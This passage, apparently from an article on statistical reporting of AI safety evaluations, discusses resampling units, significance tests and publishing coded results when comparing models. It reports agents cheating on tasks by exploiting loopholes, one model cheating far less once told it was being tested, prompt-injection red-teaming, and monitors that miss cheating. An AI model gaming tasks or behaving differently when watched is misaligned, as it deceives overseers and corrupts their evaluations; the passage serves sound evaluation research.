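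The other gaps are unresolved, though some may be reliable. The standard errors are unlikely to be as large as the worst case. For Opus 5.5, Gray Swan's interval implies a standard error of 1.7 points, less than half the largest possible value of 4.0. If Gray Swan resampled whole scenarios, many of the real standard errors are probably well below those in the table. If it resampled individual runs, the interval is probably too narrow and reflects little of the variation between scenarios.

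### Eleven environments

The scenarios share 11 environments, the simulated workplaces where agents do their tasks. If an agent that finds a loophole in one scenario tends to find it in other scenarios from the same environment, the environment is the right resampling unit.

A sign-flip test on 11 environments can't give a p-value below 2/2,048, or about 0.001. Holm's correction for 190 pairs requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.00026, so the test can't find a significant difference between any two models, even the first and last in the ranking. It could reach significance if it were limited to the pairs among at most ten models, or to comparisons of the leading model with each of the other 19.

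A single planned test comparing the first and last models would still find a significant difference. If the environments contain roughly equal numbers of scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least seven environments, so the p-value would be at most about 0.016.

Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes rates for each model in each environment. With those rates and the number of scenarios in each environment, a reader could calculate the difference between two models in each of the 11 environments and run a sign-flip test on the differences. To use scenarios as units instead, the reader would need 25 rates per model. A table of those rates for 20 models would have only 500 cells, and readers could use it to test every gap in the ranking as well as this set of scenarios allows.

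### A consistent lead and a large number of attempts

Gray Swan also tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra has a lower rate than GPT-6.2 Sol on both the chemical test (1.4% against 2.3%) and the biological test (2.9% against 3.3%), as well as on cheating. This consistency is suggestive, but a two-sided sign test on three results in the same direction gives p = 2/8 = 0.25, even if the three measures are independent. The chemical test covers 54 models, which form 1,431 pairs, so small gaps between models would need very strong evidence.

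The ranking also depends on which hazard is tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A claim that one developer's models are "safer" should therefore name the test.

Large counts can also give a false impression of precision. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make models misbehave, and one set of its figures covers 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people. Of these people, 1,179 succeeded at least once, with 157,308 successes in total, or about 133 each. Someone who finds a trick that works will use it again, so an analyst should resample participants instead of attempts. If participants chose which models to attack, the analyst would also have to check that the best attackers didn't concentrate on a few models.

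### When another evaluator gets a different gap

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have the same cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. In an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, however, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5. The results are compatible because the tests estimate the gap on different kinds of task.

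Fable 5.2's 10% average rate on the second benchmark came mostly from two environments, and its rate in almost all the others was near zero. If those two account for nearly all of the average, the benchmark can't have many more than 20 environments, because the rate in each can't exceed 100%. When we resample whole environments, about one resample in nine contains neither of the two, so the lower end of a 95% percentile interval is close to zero. An interval based on individual runs could make the same 10% look precise.

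peralice also added one line to the prompt in an environment where Fable 5.2 had cheated, stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went from 57% to 53%. The comparison between the two models therefore depends on whether they know they are being tested. It comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

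AISI describes its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records may miss some cases. It checked the monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified. But lower bounds on two rates don't give a lower bound on the gap between them. AISI found that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Assuming no false alarms, the true rates could be equal only if the share of cheating the monitor caught for Mythos Preview was about 55% of the share it caught for GPT-5.4. To rule that out, AISI would need to estimate the monitor's miss rate separately for each model.

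### What a useful report would contain

Official guidance on evaluation now covers reporting as well as testing. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models, including how to analyze and report the results. It is a companion to NIST's AI 800-3, which covers benchmark and generalized accuracy. In 2026, the Canadian AI Safety Institute advised evaluators on what to share.

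For a comparison between models, a short note beside each result would answer most of the questions in this section:

- the number of scenarios, items per scenario and runs per item
- the resampling unit and the method behind any interval or p-value
- the number of discordant items in each direction
- the number of comparisons made, including those left out of the text
- the margin behind any claim that two models are similar, and when the developer chose it

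More detailed data let readers run the tests themselves. In the running example, each further step changes the answer.

| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can calculate | Result for models A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Two failure rates and the number of items | Unpaired z-test | p = 0.050 |
| Discordant items in each direction (9 and 2) | Exact McNemar test | p = 0.065 |
| Eight scenario totals | Cluster sign-flip test | p = 0.31 |

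The last row needs only eight numbers, which fit on a single line. For a comparison between two models with one run per item, they are the most valuable data an evaluator could add to a system card.

### Publishing results without the items

Evaluators have good reasons to withhold their test items. Gray Swan keeps its items private so that they stay out of training data. A model that has trained on a test can pass it without being any safer elsewhere, which makes the comparison unfair to models that have not. Some items are also dangerous to publish, because prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon can be reused as attacks.

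Neither reason applies to a table of results in which codes replace the prompts. Each row would hold an item code, a scenario code, the model, the run and the grade. With that table, an outsider could pair the models, resample whole scenarios, count runs correctly and adjust for multiple comparisons among all the models.

Coded results still carry some risk. If a scenario's label reveals its topic and one model always fails there, an attacker learns which topic to target. The evaluator can use neutral codes or combine the most sensitive scenarios before publishing. Developers who receive detailed results after every release might also tune their models to a private test without seeing its wording, so replacing some items regularly helps. The evaluator then needs to run the older models on the new items too, to keep the comparison paired.

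If even coded results seem too revealing, the evaluator can publish paired differences or scenario totals for chosen pairs of models. Readers can then run a sign-flip test and compute a bootstrap interval for each pair, but they still need the results of all the models together to use the Romano-Wolf method.

An evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the item file before testing. A hash is a short string, computed from the file, that changes if the file does. It reveals nothing useful about the prompts, but an auditor who later sees the file can use the hash to check that the evaluator didn't drop inconvenient items after seeing the results.

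Published data would also help catch ordinary mistakes. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections. A reader can check a figure against a table of results far more easily than against another figure.

Nobody can check the grader from coded results alone, because that requires reading the answers. A developer could let a few outside auditors read a random sample of conversations if they agree not to publish them. Independent evaluators need such checks as much as developers do. According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.
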